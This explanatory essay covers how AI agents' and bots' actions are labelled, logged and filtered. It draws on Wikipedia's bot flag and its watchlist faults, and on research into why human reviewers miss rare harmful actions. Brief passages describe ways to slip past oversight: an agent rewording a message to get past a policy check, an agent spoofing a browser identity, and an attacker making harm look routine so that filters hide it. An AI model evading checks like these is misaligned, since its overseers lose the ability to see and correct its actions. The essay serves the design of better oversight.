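# Labeling the Actions of AI Agents and Deciding Who May Filter Them Out

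## What it means to label and to filter an agent's actions

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as editing a page, buying a product or sending a message, rather than only answering questions. Agents work fast and without breaks, so the people who share a website or an office system with them often want to know which actions came from software, and just as often want to hide those actions. Labels mark actions as automated, and filters hide the marked actions. Websites first built both for bots, before AI agents existed. A bot is any program that acts through an account or a connection, whether or not it uses AI.

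A hypothetical company of two hundred people keeps its project pages and supplier records in one shared online workspace. The finance department runs an agent there that makes about 400 small changes a day, correcting dates, filling in missing fields, repairing broken links and merging duplicate entries. One afternoon it merges two suppliers with nearly the same name and keeps the wrong bank account number. Nothing about the change looks unusual, and the next payment goes to the wrong firm.

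The company is the agent's *operator*, which runs the agent and is responsible for it. The *provider* is the firm that developed the agent and put it on the market. The *platform* is the service on which the agent acts, here the workspace software and the business that provides it. A colleague who looks through the recent changes each morning is a *reviewer*. An *overseer*, such as an auditor or a regulator, has authority over the operator or the platform. The supplier still waiting to be paid is a *counterparty*, someone the agent deals with. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that one organization can hold several of these roles. For example, a company that builds its own agent is both provider and operator.

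None of these parties sees everything. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which sets out what a protocol for tracing agents would need, explains that the harmed service can see the actions, the source accounts and the network traffic, while the vendor of the AI model can see the session and the customer account behind it.

### The log, the label and the filter

A *log* is the full stored record of actions, including any that a view leaves out, though it may omit details and keep entries only for a limited time. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between actions a log covers and actions an auditor can recover from it. If the entry for the bad merge reads only "supplier record updated", with a time and an account name, the log covers the merge, but nobody can recover the old account number from it. Notion, a shared-workspace product, keeps events for up to 365 days,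 according to Notion's *Audit log*, and the live feed it can send to a customer's security software leaves out the content of pages.

How easily someone can tamper with the record also matters, and Nian and colleagues grade this on a scale. At the bottom, a person with access can alter an entry without leaving a trace. In an append-only log, no one can delete or reorder entries. A hash-chained log links each entry to its neighbor with a mathematical fingerprint, so altering one breaks the links that follow. With a signed log, an outsider can verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

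A *label* is a mark that identifies an account or a single action as automated, without changing the action itself. It can appear in the log, on the screen that colleagues look at, or in both, and those are separate decisions. In Google's Workspace Studio, a tool for building agents that work in Gmail and Google Drive, an administrator chooses whether an action appears under the agent's name or its owner's, but the audit log records the agent and the owner either way, according to Quinney's *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (2026). The agent's name is the default only for newly created automations, according to Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026).

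A label missing from the log does more damage than one missing from the screen. Suppose the company has a rule that no agent may change bank details without a person's approval. To check the rule, an auditor needs to know for each change whether an agent made it and whether a person approved it. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the check returns "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated", however many events the log contains.

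A *filter* is a rule that removes some actions from a view without deleting them from the log. The rule can use the label ("leave out everything automated") or any other property, such as the date or the kind of change. The *default view* is what a person sees before changing any settings. Filters matter most in the default view, because a reader who never chose the filter may not know that it exists. Notion shows every event in its audit log by default, newest first, and offers a filter by "person or agent". MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, uses a *bot flag* to keep automated edits out of the default list of recent changes. If the finance department's list of changes works like MediaWiki's, the bad merge is in the log with a correct label, but the reviewer who opens the list in the morning will not see it.

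### Hiding, undoing, deleting and refusing

Hiding a change does not undo it. The wrong account number is still in the supplier's record, and the payment software will still use it.

People easily confuse two meanings of "deleting" an action: reversing its effect and erasing its log entry. Restoring the old account number reverses the effect, and is better called undoing. Erasing the log entry destroys the evidence and leaves the wrong number in place.

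Refusing happens earlier than all of these, before the change takes effect. According to Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions*, the owner of a page can remove an agent from that page, even without access to the agent itself. Quinney describes rules that block a step or hold it until a person confirms it.

| What someone does to the merge | Is the change in force? | Is it in the log? | Is it in the default view? |
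|---|---|---|---|
| Hides it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Undoes it | No | Yes, with the reversal | Yes, unless a filter hides it |
| Deletes its log entry | Yes | No | No |
| Refuses it | No | Only if the platform logs attempts | Depends on the platform |

The entry for refused attempts is easy to neglect. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the log records only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent passed the check the first time or found a way around the policy.

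### Labels on accounts and labels on actions

A label on an account covers everything the account does, which is enough when the agent has an account that nobody else uses. But when the agent works inside a person's account, for example because the finance manager connected it to her own login, only labels on individual actions can separate its work from hers. If the platform marks her whole account as automated, the filter hides her own edits along with the agent's. If it doesn't, the agent's 400 changes a day appear to be hers.

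Whether such a label is possible depends on how the agent gets its access. Software usually proves its right to act by presenting a token, a digital credential, with each request. *RFC 8693*, an internet standard for exchanging these tokens, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent receives some of the person's rights and is "indistinguishable" from the person wherever those rights apply. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and acts as the person's representative.

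Agents often work by impersonating a person, so the platform records the agent's action exactly as it would record the person's, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity. Delegation fixes this by identifying both the person and the agent. The person authorizes the agent, and a server issues a token with the person's identifier in a field named "sub" and the agent's in a field named "act". The platform reads both when a request arrives and writes them into its log. Gmail's log similarly labels an agent's actions inside a person's account. When Google's assistant Gemini opens a message on a user's behalf, the entry names Gemini as the acting application (Google, *Updates to Gmail log events*, 2025).

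Agents that click and type in an ordinary browser are harder to label. They use the page as the user would, so their requests carry no separate identifier, and South considers it nearly impossible to tell their actions from the user's.

An action label can also be accurate but incomplete. Suppose the finance agent hands the list of duplicates to another agent, which calls a merging tool. A log entry that names only the merging tool is accurate but leaves out who wanted the merge. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this an "attribution gap", in which every step has a valid identity but no trail leads back to a task that a person authorized. Under *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for agent systems, each entry should include, among other things, who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it and under whose authority. IMDA wants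 the record to show whether the agent acted independently or for a named person. An account label can't show this, because the same agent may do both.

All of this stays inside the workspace. If the agent writes to the supplier from the manager's address, the supplier sees an email from the manager, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that such a recipient may not know an AI system is involved. Who gets to see a label is therefore a separate choice, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one in its proposal for agent identifiers, monitoring and logs.

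### Four ways a label can arise

The easiest label to apply is one that the operator declares, by ticking a box, putting "bot" in the account name, or having the software identify itself in its *user-agent string*, the line of text that identifies a program to a website. Nothing ensures that the declaration is true. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical log in which an intruding agent goes by the name "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", and warns against concluding from the name that Anthropic, which makes Claude, told it to intrude. An agent can also pass itself off as a person using a browser. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, lists some whose user-agent strings resemble Chrome's.

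Under registration, an operator applies to an authority, which reviews the application, issues the label if it approves, and can later revoke it. IMDA recommends a version of this within companies, with one central system issuing every agent's identity and tying it to a department, a human user or a supervising agent. The label's value depends on how well the authority checks applicants. South criticizes registration schemes in which any program can enroll itself and receive credentials, because they fill up with clients that nobody can connect to a real developer.

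A platform can also infer, without the operator's help, that software is acting. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, list the usual clues: the user-agent string, the reputation of the internet address, traces of a browser running without a screen, and requests made faster than a human could make them. The inference can be wrong, because a person who works very quickly may look like a bot and an agent that uses a normal browser at a normal pace may look like a person. Unlike declaration and registration, though, inference can catch operators who would rather avoid a label.

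The strongest label is a cryptographic signature. The operator or provider signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a matching public key. Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (which writes technical standards for the internet), works this way, and South likens it to a "passport for agents". A valid signature proves that the holder of the key sent the request, but not that a person approved the action or that the action is harmless.

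With all four methods, a label is evidence that an action was automated, but a missing label is poor evidence that a human took it. The operator may have declared nothing or skipped registration, the platform may have guessed wrong, or the agent may not sign its requests. A filter that sorts actions into "automated" and "everything else" will therefore leave some agents' actions mixed in with people's.

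### The trade-off

Reading one agent's 400 daily changes at thirty seconds each takes three hours and twenty minutes, so ten such agents would produce more than thirty hours of reading every day. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that monitoring, a standard remedy in the economics of delegation for an agent one cannot fully trust, may not work on agents that act at superhuman speed and scale. People who try to monitor them anyway get worse at it. South describes "consent fatigue", in which users faced with endless requests start approving them by reflex, and IMDA adds automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has been reliable so far.

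A filter can hide *routine actions*, those in a class that someone has judged too safe or too common to need individual review. Whoever defines the class has to do so in advance, using properties that software can read, such as who acted and what kind of change it was. Harm is rarely one of those properties, so the bad merge falls in the same class as every good one. Once the class is hidden, an agent can repeat the same mistake for months unnoticed, and an attacker who learns what the filter hides has a good reason to make an attack look routine.

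Showing every action exhausts reviewers, but if routine actions are hidden, reviewers will miss any harm among them. Better labels do not solve this problem, because they make a filter more accurate about who acted, while reviewers need to know whether the action was right.

A label that lets a reviewer set automated changes aside also lets a platform reject them, which its designers may not have intended. Changing the rule from sorting to refusing takes little work. Chan and colleagues expect some services to turn away agents whose identifiers lack certain guarantees, such as security guarantees. Pattison and colleagues object that platforms already block agents or degrade their access, often in secret, and do little to distinguish malicious bots from agents that users have authorized. Refusal can be sensible, and the company in the example might well decide to keep every agent away from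 bank details. But an operator who expects to be shut out has a reason to leave the label off, and if the label depends on the operator's own declaration, nobody else will add it.

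## How Wikipedia marks bot edits and hides them by default

Wikipedia's volunteers have faced this trade-off since 2002, when the first bot began to edit the site. Bots now update statistics, fix links and undo vandalism, among other chores. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports that Wikipedia received an average of 5.7 edits a second in 2024 and that approved bots made nearly 40% of them. That is a little under 200,000 bot edits a day. The total must cover all language editions, since English Wikipedia gets just over two edits a second by Wikipedia's own count.

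Wikipedia's *Bots/Dictionary* explains that editors use "bot flag" to mean both an account's membership in the group of approved bots and the mark on a single edit. It is clearer to call the first the *bot right* and the second the *bot flag*, because an account with the right can make edits without the flag.

### Who gets the right

Suppose an editor, Ana, wants a program to repair links to a newspaper that has moved its archive. Other language editions set their own rules, but on English Wikipedia she has to follow Wikipedia's bot policy, described here as of May 2024. She creates a separate account for the program, with a name such as "ArchiveLinkBot" and a user page that identifies her as its operator. She then files a public request that states exactly what the bot will do, how often and how fast, and gives evidence that other editors want it done. Anyone can comment on the request,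 with or without an account.

The Bot Approvals Group, made up of community-approved volunteers who know how to write and run bots, decides on the request. A member usually allows a short trial, in which the bot runs slowly enough for others to check its work, and Ana watches its edits and fixes its mistakes. The group can skip the trial for a simple, uncontroversial task. If the trial goes well and the task has support, the group approves it, and a bureaucrat (a user who can change other people's permissions) gives the account the bot right. Bureaucrats formally make the final decision, but they usually defer to the group.

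According to the policy, these requirements exist because bots can edit far faster than people, can do severe damage when they malfunction, and get less scrutiny on each edit. Hiding bot edits by default contributes to that lower scrutiny, so the community does much of its checking beforehand, on a sample of edits.

Approval covers a specific task, and the policy restricts which tasks qualify. Unsupervised bots generally may not correct spelling, because nobody can foresee every case in which an odd spelling is right. The dictionary gives the example of a bot that changes "Dr. Suess" to "Dr. Seuss" and misnames a real Dr. Hans Suess. There are a few exceptions, such as bots that undo vandalism with a false-alarm rate the community has accepted. Software cannot tell from an edit whether it is harmful, so English Wikipedia mostly allows bots to make only the kinds of edit that need no judgment.

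Once ArchiveLinkBot is running, Ana is responsible for everything it does and must repair any damage. She can fix small faults in the program without asking, but a new task usually requires a new request. The bot should stay under twenty edits a minute unless it has explicit approval to go faster. Under the policy, a bot that makes edits at other editors' request should preferably do so through the requester's account. If it uses its own account, it must verify the requester's identity and disclose their name publicly, typically in the edit summary. Only an administrator may run a bot with administrator powers, and the bot normally loses those powers if its operator does.

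Any administrator can block a bot that runs without approval or breaks the terms of its approval. Taking away the bot right is slower. Editors ask for a re-examination on a public noticeboard, which may lead to new conditions, the loss of approval for one task, or removal from the bot group. Bureaucrats handle the removal, again with the approvals group's advice, according to Wikipedia's page on their role. A bot also loses the right, after a week's notice, if neither it nor its operator has been active for two years.

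### The path of one edit

When ArchiveLinkBot finds a dead link, it logs in, typically with a "bot password", a second credential that gives a program only some of the account's powers. It then sends MediaWiki the page's new text and a parameter requesting the bot flag. A bot can also send "bot=0" to leave the flag off. Bots that notify people about ongoing discussions commonly edit without the flag so that their notices aren't hidden.

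MediaWiki then records the edit in two tables, which its *Manual:recentchanges table* compares. The revision table feeds the page history and usually keeps its entries for a long time or forever. The recent-changes table feeds the lists that reviewers use, and MediaWiki regularly purges its old rows. Each row in this table holds the time, the account, the page, the edit summary, and the page's size before and after. Unlike the revision table, it also has a field called "rc_bot", which contains 1 if the edit carries the flag and 0 if it does not.

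When a reader opens the list of recent changes, MediaWiki leaves out bot edits, which are the rows with a 1. The reader can change this with two checkboxes, "Bot" and "Human (not bot)". Developers specified how these work in *Implement functionality for RC page 'Automated contribution' filters*, a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public site where they track faults and requests. Ticking one box shows only that kind of edit, while ticking both or neither shows everything. A bold "b" appears beside each bot edit in the list.

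The bot flag can also end up on edits that people made by hand. *Rollback* is a function that reverses the latest edits to a page in one step. If a user with the right permissions, such as an administrator, adds "bot=1" to the rollback link, MediaWiki flags both the reversal and the edits it reversed. When an administrator uses this method to remove a vandal's insults from 300 pages, MediaWiki hides about 600 entries from the default list of changes and records the vandal's edits as bot edits. One developer explained on Wikimedia Phabricator that the flag indicates that lists of changes should leave the edit out by default. In practice, the flag serves to hide an edit from those lists, and it usually, but not always, means that software made the edit.

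Apart from rollback, people have no ordinary way to add the flag afterwards. If Ana's bot runs for a week without it, those edits stay in the default list until MediaWiki purges them. An open request on Wikimedia Phabricator, *Allow sysops and/or bot operators to retroactively mark bot edits as bot*, proposes a tool to correct such batches. According to another Phabricator task, a program also cannot flag individual deletions, page protections, blocks or changes of user rights. For these actions, the filter checks whether the account is currently in the bot group, so automated actions from any other account appear as a person's.

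### Watchlists, and the human edits that vanish from them

Each registered editor also has a *watchlist*, which shows recent changes to the pages that editor has chosen to follow. Editors once disagreed about whether watchlists should have an option to hide bot edits. In a request on Wikimedia Phabricator, one editor complained that bots had made the watchlist unusable by flooding it with edits to articles about particular years. The site-wide list of recent changes already had a "hide bots" option, and Danish Wikipedia had reportedly offered one for watchlists for eight months. Another participant objected that a watchlist exists to show every change to the pages its owner follows, including changes by bots. A third pointed out that if watchlists still showed bot edits by default, nothing would change for editors who liked them as they were.

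Editors did get the option to hide bot edits. It is a personal preference, as the source code in Wikimedia's *Code Coverage* shows, and bot edits stay visible unless an editor changes it. That seems better for a list people rely on to protect particular pages, because bot edits are hidden only from editors who chose to hide them.

Suppose a vandal changes a date of birth in an article at 10:00, and ArchiveLinkBot repairs a link in the same article at 10:05. A watchlist normally shows only the latest edit to each page, which here is the bot's. If an editor hides bot edits, MediaWiki does not show the 10:00 edit instead, so the article disappears from the watchlist. Each setting is harmless alone, but together they hide a human edit from the people most likely to catch it.

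The editor erich.martinson reported the fault in *Default to most recent non-bot edit when "hide bots" option is enabled* and suspected that it puzzled many users. Wikimedia Phabricator lists that report as "resolved" only because its author recognized it as a duplicate of an older one. One commenter dates the main task, *Watchlist should show prior entries to a page*, to 2007. It was still open in March 2026, with high priority.

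In December 2016 the editor Opabinia_regalis wrote that the fault was also causing "mutual frustration" on English Wikipedia between operators of maintenance bots and vandal-fighters who did not want to miss bad edits. Any harmless bot edit could hide a bad edit, so the vandal-fighters had reason to resent even good bots. A proposal to fix the fault got 33 votes in that year's Wikimedia community wish list survey and came 47th out of 265.

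The basic fix is simple to describe. The watchlist should leave out bot edits first and then show the latest of what remains. One developer wrote an experimental patch in 2017 and found that the code for edits was so entangled with the code for logged actions, such as page protections, that changing how one appeared changed the other. Some editors also wanted more than the basic fix, because if a bot had already undone vandalism, the corrected watchlist would still show the vandal's edit as the latest human one, and editors would click on it for nothing. Opabinia_regalis thought missed vandalism mattered more than a wasted click, which is surely right, but the additional request made it harder to settle what the fix should do. Another volunteer started a new patch in 2024, but developers have merged neither.

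Hiding minor edits or edits by unregistered users has the same effect, which makes the fault easy to exploit. A vandal can follow a bad edit with a trivial one marked as minor, and neither will appear on the watchlist of anyone who hides minor edits. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Hiding bot edits in the Wikipedia Watchlist also hides edits by humans*, a 2024 report, points out that a vandal could also damage an article and then ask Citation bot, which tidies references on request, to fix something small in it. The report gives no example of anyone doing so. According to the report, removing the filter altogether would be better than leaving it as it was.

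Editors can avoid this fault by turning on the preference "Expand watchlist to show all changes, not just the most recent". The filter then hides the bot's edit but still shows the vandal's. The setting makes the watchlist longer, and editors who don't know about the fault have no reason to look for it.

### The same problem in email alerts

Editors can also ask for an email when someone changes a page on their watchlist. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Stop sending change notification email if edit is done by a bot* records that developers stopped sending these alerts for bot edits in February 2024. At first they gave little explanation, for security reasons. It later emerged that the alerts had amounted to about 200,000 emails on a normal day, and that in January a bot had edited fast enough to bring down the mail servers. Password resets and login notices went missing, and Gmail stopped accepting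 mail from Wikipedia. An attacker with a stolen bot account could have done the same on purpose.

MediaWiki limits how fast ordinary accounts can edit but exempts bots. Bot status grants both this exemption and the power to hide edits, so an operator who needs only the speed gets both. The new email rule has a similar flaw, because it checks whether the account has the bot right and ignores the flag on the edit. An edit that a bot leaves unflagged so that people will notice it therefore still triggers no email. One volunteer proposed checking the flag instead and limiting the speed of unflagged edits, but then found that the part of MediaWiki that enforces speed limits cannot access the flag.

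After the change, one user reported getting no alerts about a page once a bot had edited it, even when people edited it later. An older discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator describes the same behavior, where later edits to a page trigger no alert if a bot's edit triggered none. The developer behind the 2024 change apologized for the disruption and said there had been no other choice. That seems right, since password resets were going missing, but editors who rely on email can now miss vandalism just as those who rely on a filtered watchlist can.

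### Page histories forget the flag

A page history lists every edit to one page. MediaWiki builds it from the revision table, which has no field for the bot flag, so the history cannot show which edits were flagged. Someone looking at ArchiveLinkBot's repair a year later sees the account's name and the edit summary, and has to infer from these whether a bot made the edit.

According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Mark bot edits in histories*, a developer added a field for the bot flag to MediaWiki's code in 2007, but another soon removed it because changes to such a large database table need planning. Developers also discussed storing the flag in the existing field for minor edits, but that would have broken other people's programs. Years later, a commenter noted that the change gets harder every year as the table grows. The task is still open, with low priority.

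Some developers saw no need for the bot flag in page histories. The developer who described it as a signal to lists of changes argued that it was more or less meaningless in a history. That follows if the flag only controls what appears in a list of recent changes, but people have found other uses for it. One operator wanted a bot to find the last human edit to a page but could not make it do so reliably. English Wikipedia has automated processes that look for drafts no human has edited in six months, and a routine bot edit can make an abandoned draft look active. People who read histories by eye also have trouble, especially on small wikis, where a long run of bot edits can bury the few human ones.

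One substitute for the flag is to look up which accounts have the bot right and treat all their edits as bot edits. A volunteer wrote a patch along these lines for Wikimedia Phabricator's *filter history of edits on bots (hidebots=1)*. Reviewers found that it would show fewer entries per page than the reader had asked for, a fixable problem. The more serious objection was that some bots deliberately leave the flag off so that people will see their edits, and the patch would hide those edits anyway. It would also apply today's list of bots to edits from years ago, when an account may have had a different status.

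MediaWiki thus deletes the only exact record of the flag each time it purges the recent-changes table. Nian and colleagues proved that an auditor cannot check a rule against a field missing from the log. For this reason, page histories cannot show whether a bot flagged its edits properly in 2019.

### Bot edits without the flag

Bot edits can also be saved without the flag. In July 2022 an operator found that edits by "Dušan Kreheľ (bot)" were appearing in the default list, although the account had the bot right and the program requested the flag for each edit. A database query on Persian Wikipedia found 2,123 edits by the bot, all with a 0 in the field for the flag. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Changes by bot account are listed, though "Hide bots" filter is activated* attributes the problem to the bot password, for which the operator had not ticked a permission called "highvolume". Without that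 permission, MediaWiki accepted the edits but did not apply the flag.

The operator fixed the problem by ticking the box. Developers changed no code and classed the report as invalid, though one participant asked for better documentation because the name "highvolume" does not suggest that it controls the flag. Operators can catch a related mistake by having the program request an error message whenever its login lacks the bot right. Before the fix, readers of the list had mistaken 2,123 automated edits for a person's work. This failure was milder than the one in watchlists because it showed reviewers too many edits without hiding any.

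A bot whose operator never sought approval also goes unflagged. In wikt.3.connelm's *Identify bot edits from accounts that lack bot flag*, an editor of Wiktionary, Wikipedia's sister dictionary, asked MediaWiki's developers to recognize edits from a common bot-writing toolkit and mark them in the list. The editor wanted to catch people creating entries in bulk before they got too far. One developer replied that automatic detection was dangerous because, if MediaWiki gave the bot right to anything that looked like a bot, a vandal could imitate one and have the damage hidden.

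The two were talking about different things, as wikt.3.connelm pointed out. The request was for a mark that would draw attention to an edit. Uncertain detection is much safer for highlighting edits than for hiding them, because wrongly highlighting a person's edit wastes a few seconds of a reviewer's time, while wrongly hiding an edit may let vandalism through. The developers declined the request anyway. A malicious bot could have avoided detection by pretending to be human, but the mark would still have helped with careless operators, whom the editor had in mind.

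### Edits that arrive from Wikidata

Wikidata is a shared database of facts, such as city populations, that Wikipedias in all languages can use. When someone changes a figure there, the Wikipedia articles that use it change too, so Wikipedia's reviewers need to know about it. As Wikimedia's *Change propagation* describes, Wikidata stores each change in a buffer, then runs a job that passes it to the wikis that use the data. Those wikis can list it among their own recent changes.

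Bots make about 90% of the changes on Wikidata, according to *Add bot flag to change propagation parameter*, a 2025 task on Wikimedia Phabricator. The task reported that Wikidata was not passing on the bot flag. If so, Wikipedia readers who chose to see changes from Wikidata but not from bots would have seen the bot changes anyway, with perhaps one human change in ten among them. The planned fix was to include the flag in the data that Wikidata sends. When engineers returned to the task some weeks later, they found a line of code that already did this. The closing comment reads, in part, "Either someone fixed it in the last 2 months ..." The flag now arrives, but nobody seems to have established whether it ever failed to.

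Even with correct flags, the volume of Wikidata edits is a problem. In June 2026, in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Consider injecting only non-autopatrolled edits of Wikidata to recent changes*, a developer proposed the more drastic step of no longer sending the Wikipedias any edits that MediaWiki automatically counts as reviewed. These are edits by bots, administrators and other trusted users, and they made up 97.3% of all Wikidata edits and 96.5% of a sample of about 1,000 that had reached English Wikipedia. The change would cut the flow to around 3% of its present size and speed up the lists. The argument is that hardly anyone on Wikipedia needs to know when a bot updates the population of Berlin from an official database.

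The proposal would go further than the bot flag. Readers can choose to show flagged edits, but no Wikipedia setting could show Wikidata changes that were never sent there, so anyone who wanted to see them would have to follow the item on Wikidata. The proposal would also hide changes by trusted people as well as bots. According to the proposal, both make mistakes, but the noise is the bigger problem. One participant objected that it would serve only people hunting for vandalism, when others may read the list for different reasons, and asked for user research first. The proposal was still open as of the latest comments, and there was a suggestion to try it on a few Wikipedias where Wikidata changes crowd out nearly everything else.

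### What the design assumes

Despite these faults, the arrangement has let volunteers run an encyclopedia on which programs make well over a third of the edits. It has worked in large part because of conditions outside the software, and an AI agent may not meet them.

Ana could describe her bot's task in a paragraph, and the approvals group could learn most of what it needed to know from a trial of a few dozen edits, because the next ten thousand would look the same. An agent told to "improve articles about chemistry" decides what to do on each page, so the group would learn much less from a trial. Most of the agent's edits would also depend on context, and the policy doesn't let unsupervised bots make such edits. Since March 2026, English Wikipedia has also barred editors from using language models to write or rewrite article text, with a few exceptions.

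The flag also has only two values, and much editing fits neither. *Exploring the Spectrum between Human Editing and Bot Editing with Wikipedia Metadata* (Wang, Ahamed and Matthews, 2026) studies the tags that MediaWiki attaches to edits to show which tool produced them. It sorts the tags by whether they imply a person, a bot or both, and by how much of the work was automatic. Many common tags fall in between because they mark tools that prepare changes in bulk but leave a person to start and review them. Some tags that looked like bot tags turned out to have been used first by a human editor. The existing tags also largely miss editing with generative AI. The bot policy partly handles such mixed cases by judging conduct, so someone who makes fast, careless edits in bulk has to stop, whether or not a program made them. That works for disputes, but filtering requires edits to be classified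 in advance.

ArchiveLinkBot's user page identifies its operator, Ana, who has a record as an editor and must answer questions about the bot and clean up its mistakes. Hiding the bot's edits would be reckless without someone like her, because reviewers see fewer of them and need a person who will respond when they find a problem. If an agent edits through a borrowed login, or for someone who has never taken part in Wikipedia, reviewers have nobody to ask.

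Finally, a bot edit that Wikipedia hides by default is still visible elsewhere on the site. Anyone who reads the article sees the result, the page history keeps the old text, and any editor can restore it, in most cases without special permission. If reviewers miss a bad bot edit, a reader may still notice it a few days later and correct it in a minute. The company with the two suppliers kept its record in a private workspace, where there were no such readers, and restoring the old account number would not have recovered the payment.

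## How review fails when every action is shown

People who can see every action still overlook harmful ones, so hiding nothing, the simplest fix for the fault in Wikipedia's watchlist, would not be enough. Reviewers may not have time to read everything. More hours would solve that, but attention declines over a long session, and even alert reviewers miss harmful actions more often when those actions are rare.

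### More changes than reviewers can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that ran short of review time. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reads before it is merged into the product. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

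The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing code grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and software took over much of the reading.

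| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but reviewers commented no more often even though the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

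The company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI, and by the end about 90% of all pull requests had the label. A label that common does little to help reviewers choose what to read. He et al. found that, among pull requests by the same author in the same month, people were about as likely to review labeled ones as unlabeled ones.

Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-labeled change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Much of the human review the company lost may also have caught few problems in the first place. The study covers one company with unusually generous AI budgets, so other firms may see less growth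 in output and less strain on reviewers.

### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Three measures help to separate a lack of time from failures of attention. The finance agent makes 400 changes a day, or 10,000 in twenty-five working days. Suppose 10 of those 10,000 are harmful. The *base rate*, the share of all changes that are harmful, is then 0.1%. A reviewer who reads all 10,000 and catches 7 of the 10 harmful ones has a *hit rate* of 70%. If she also flags 100 of the 9,990 good changes, her *false-alarm rate* is about 1%.

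Only 7 of the 107 changes she flagged are harmful, about one in fifteen, so her colleagues will spend most of their follow-up time on good changes. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on computer-security teams, calls this the base-rate fallacy. When real attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

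A reviewer can miss more harm for two reasons. She may get worse at telling good changes from bad ones, which psychologists call a loss of *sensitivity*. Or she may tell them apart as well as before but demand more evidence before flagging a change, which is a shift in her *criterion*. A stricter criterion lowers both her hit rate and her false-alarm rate, so a reviewer who raises few false alarms may be flagging very little.

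### Attention over a long watch

In 1943 British Air Force radar operators were failing to spot German submarines, and the Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he built a plain clock whose hand moved in regular steps and occasionally jumped two at once. Observers watched it for two hours and reported the double jumps. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first thirty minutes and more slowly after that. Psychologists now call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

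*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth found a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance, but urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. A manager who responds to a missed error by reminding reviewers to concentrate is repeating the approach that didn't work.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Many early experiments found that observers' criterion became stricter while their sensitivity stayed the same. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity usually fell too. Klein and Feltmate report recent doubts about that result, partly because observers in many of these studies raise so few false alarms that sensitivity is hard to measure. They also point to the simpler possibility that people stop looking for a while. Someone who is daydreaming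 raises no alarms, true or false, which can look in the data like both a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity.

### Rare harm is easier to miss

People also miss rare things when they have unlimited time to look. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for target objects in simulated baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when 50% of the scans contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means base rate.

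Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether experts also miss more targets at their real jobs when targets are rare. They mixed 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the ordinary work of fourteen radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of the images the radiologists read showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 images in a laboratory session, knowing it was a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the fifteen cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible enough to find.

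Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the base rate. They argue that motivation cannot explain the gap, because radiologists should care more about apparently real patients than about an exercise. The result also fits a large body of laboratory work. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The shift was not significantly smaller for professionals than for novices.

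Some of this evidence probably exaggerates the effect. Caruso and colleagues found that smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. Being told hundreds of times that they were right to report nothing teaches people to expect nothing. Reviewers outside the laboratory seldom get such immediate feedback, so the effect on them may be smaller.

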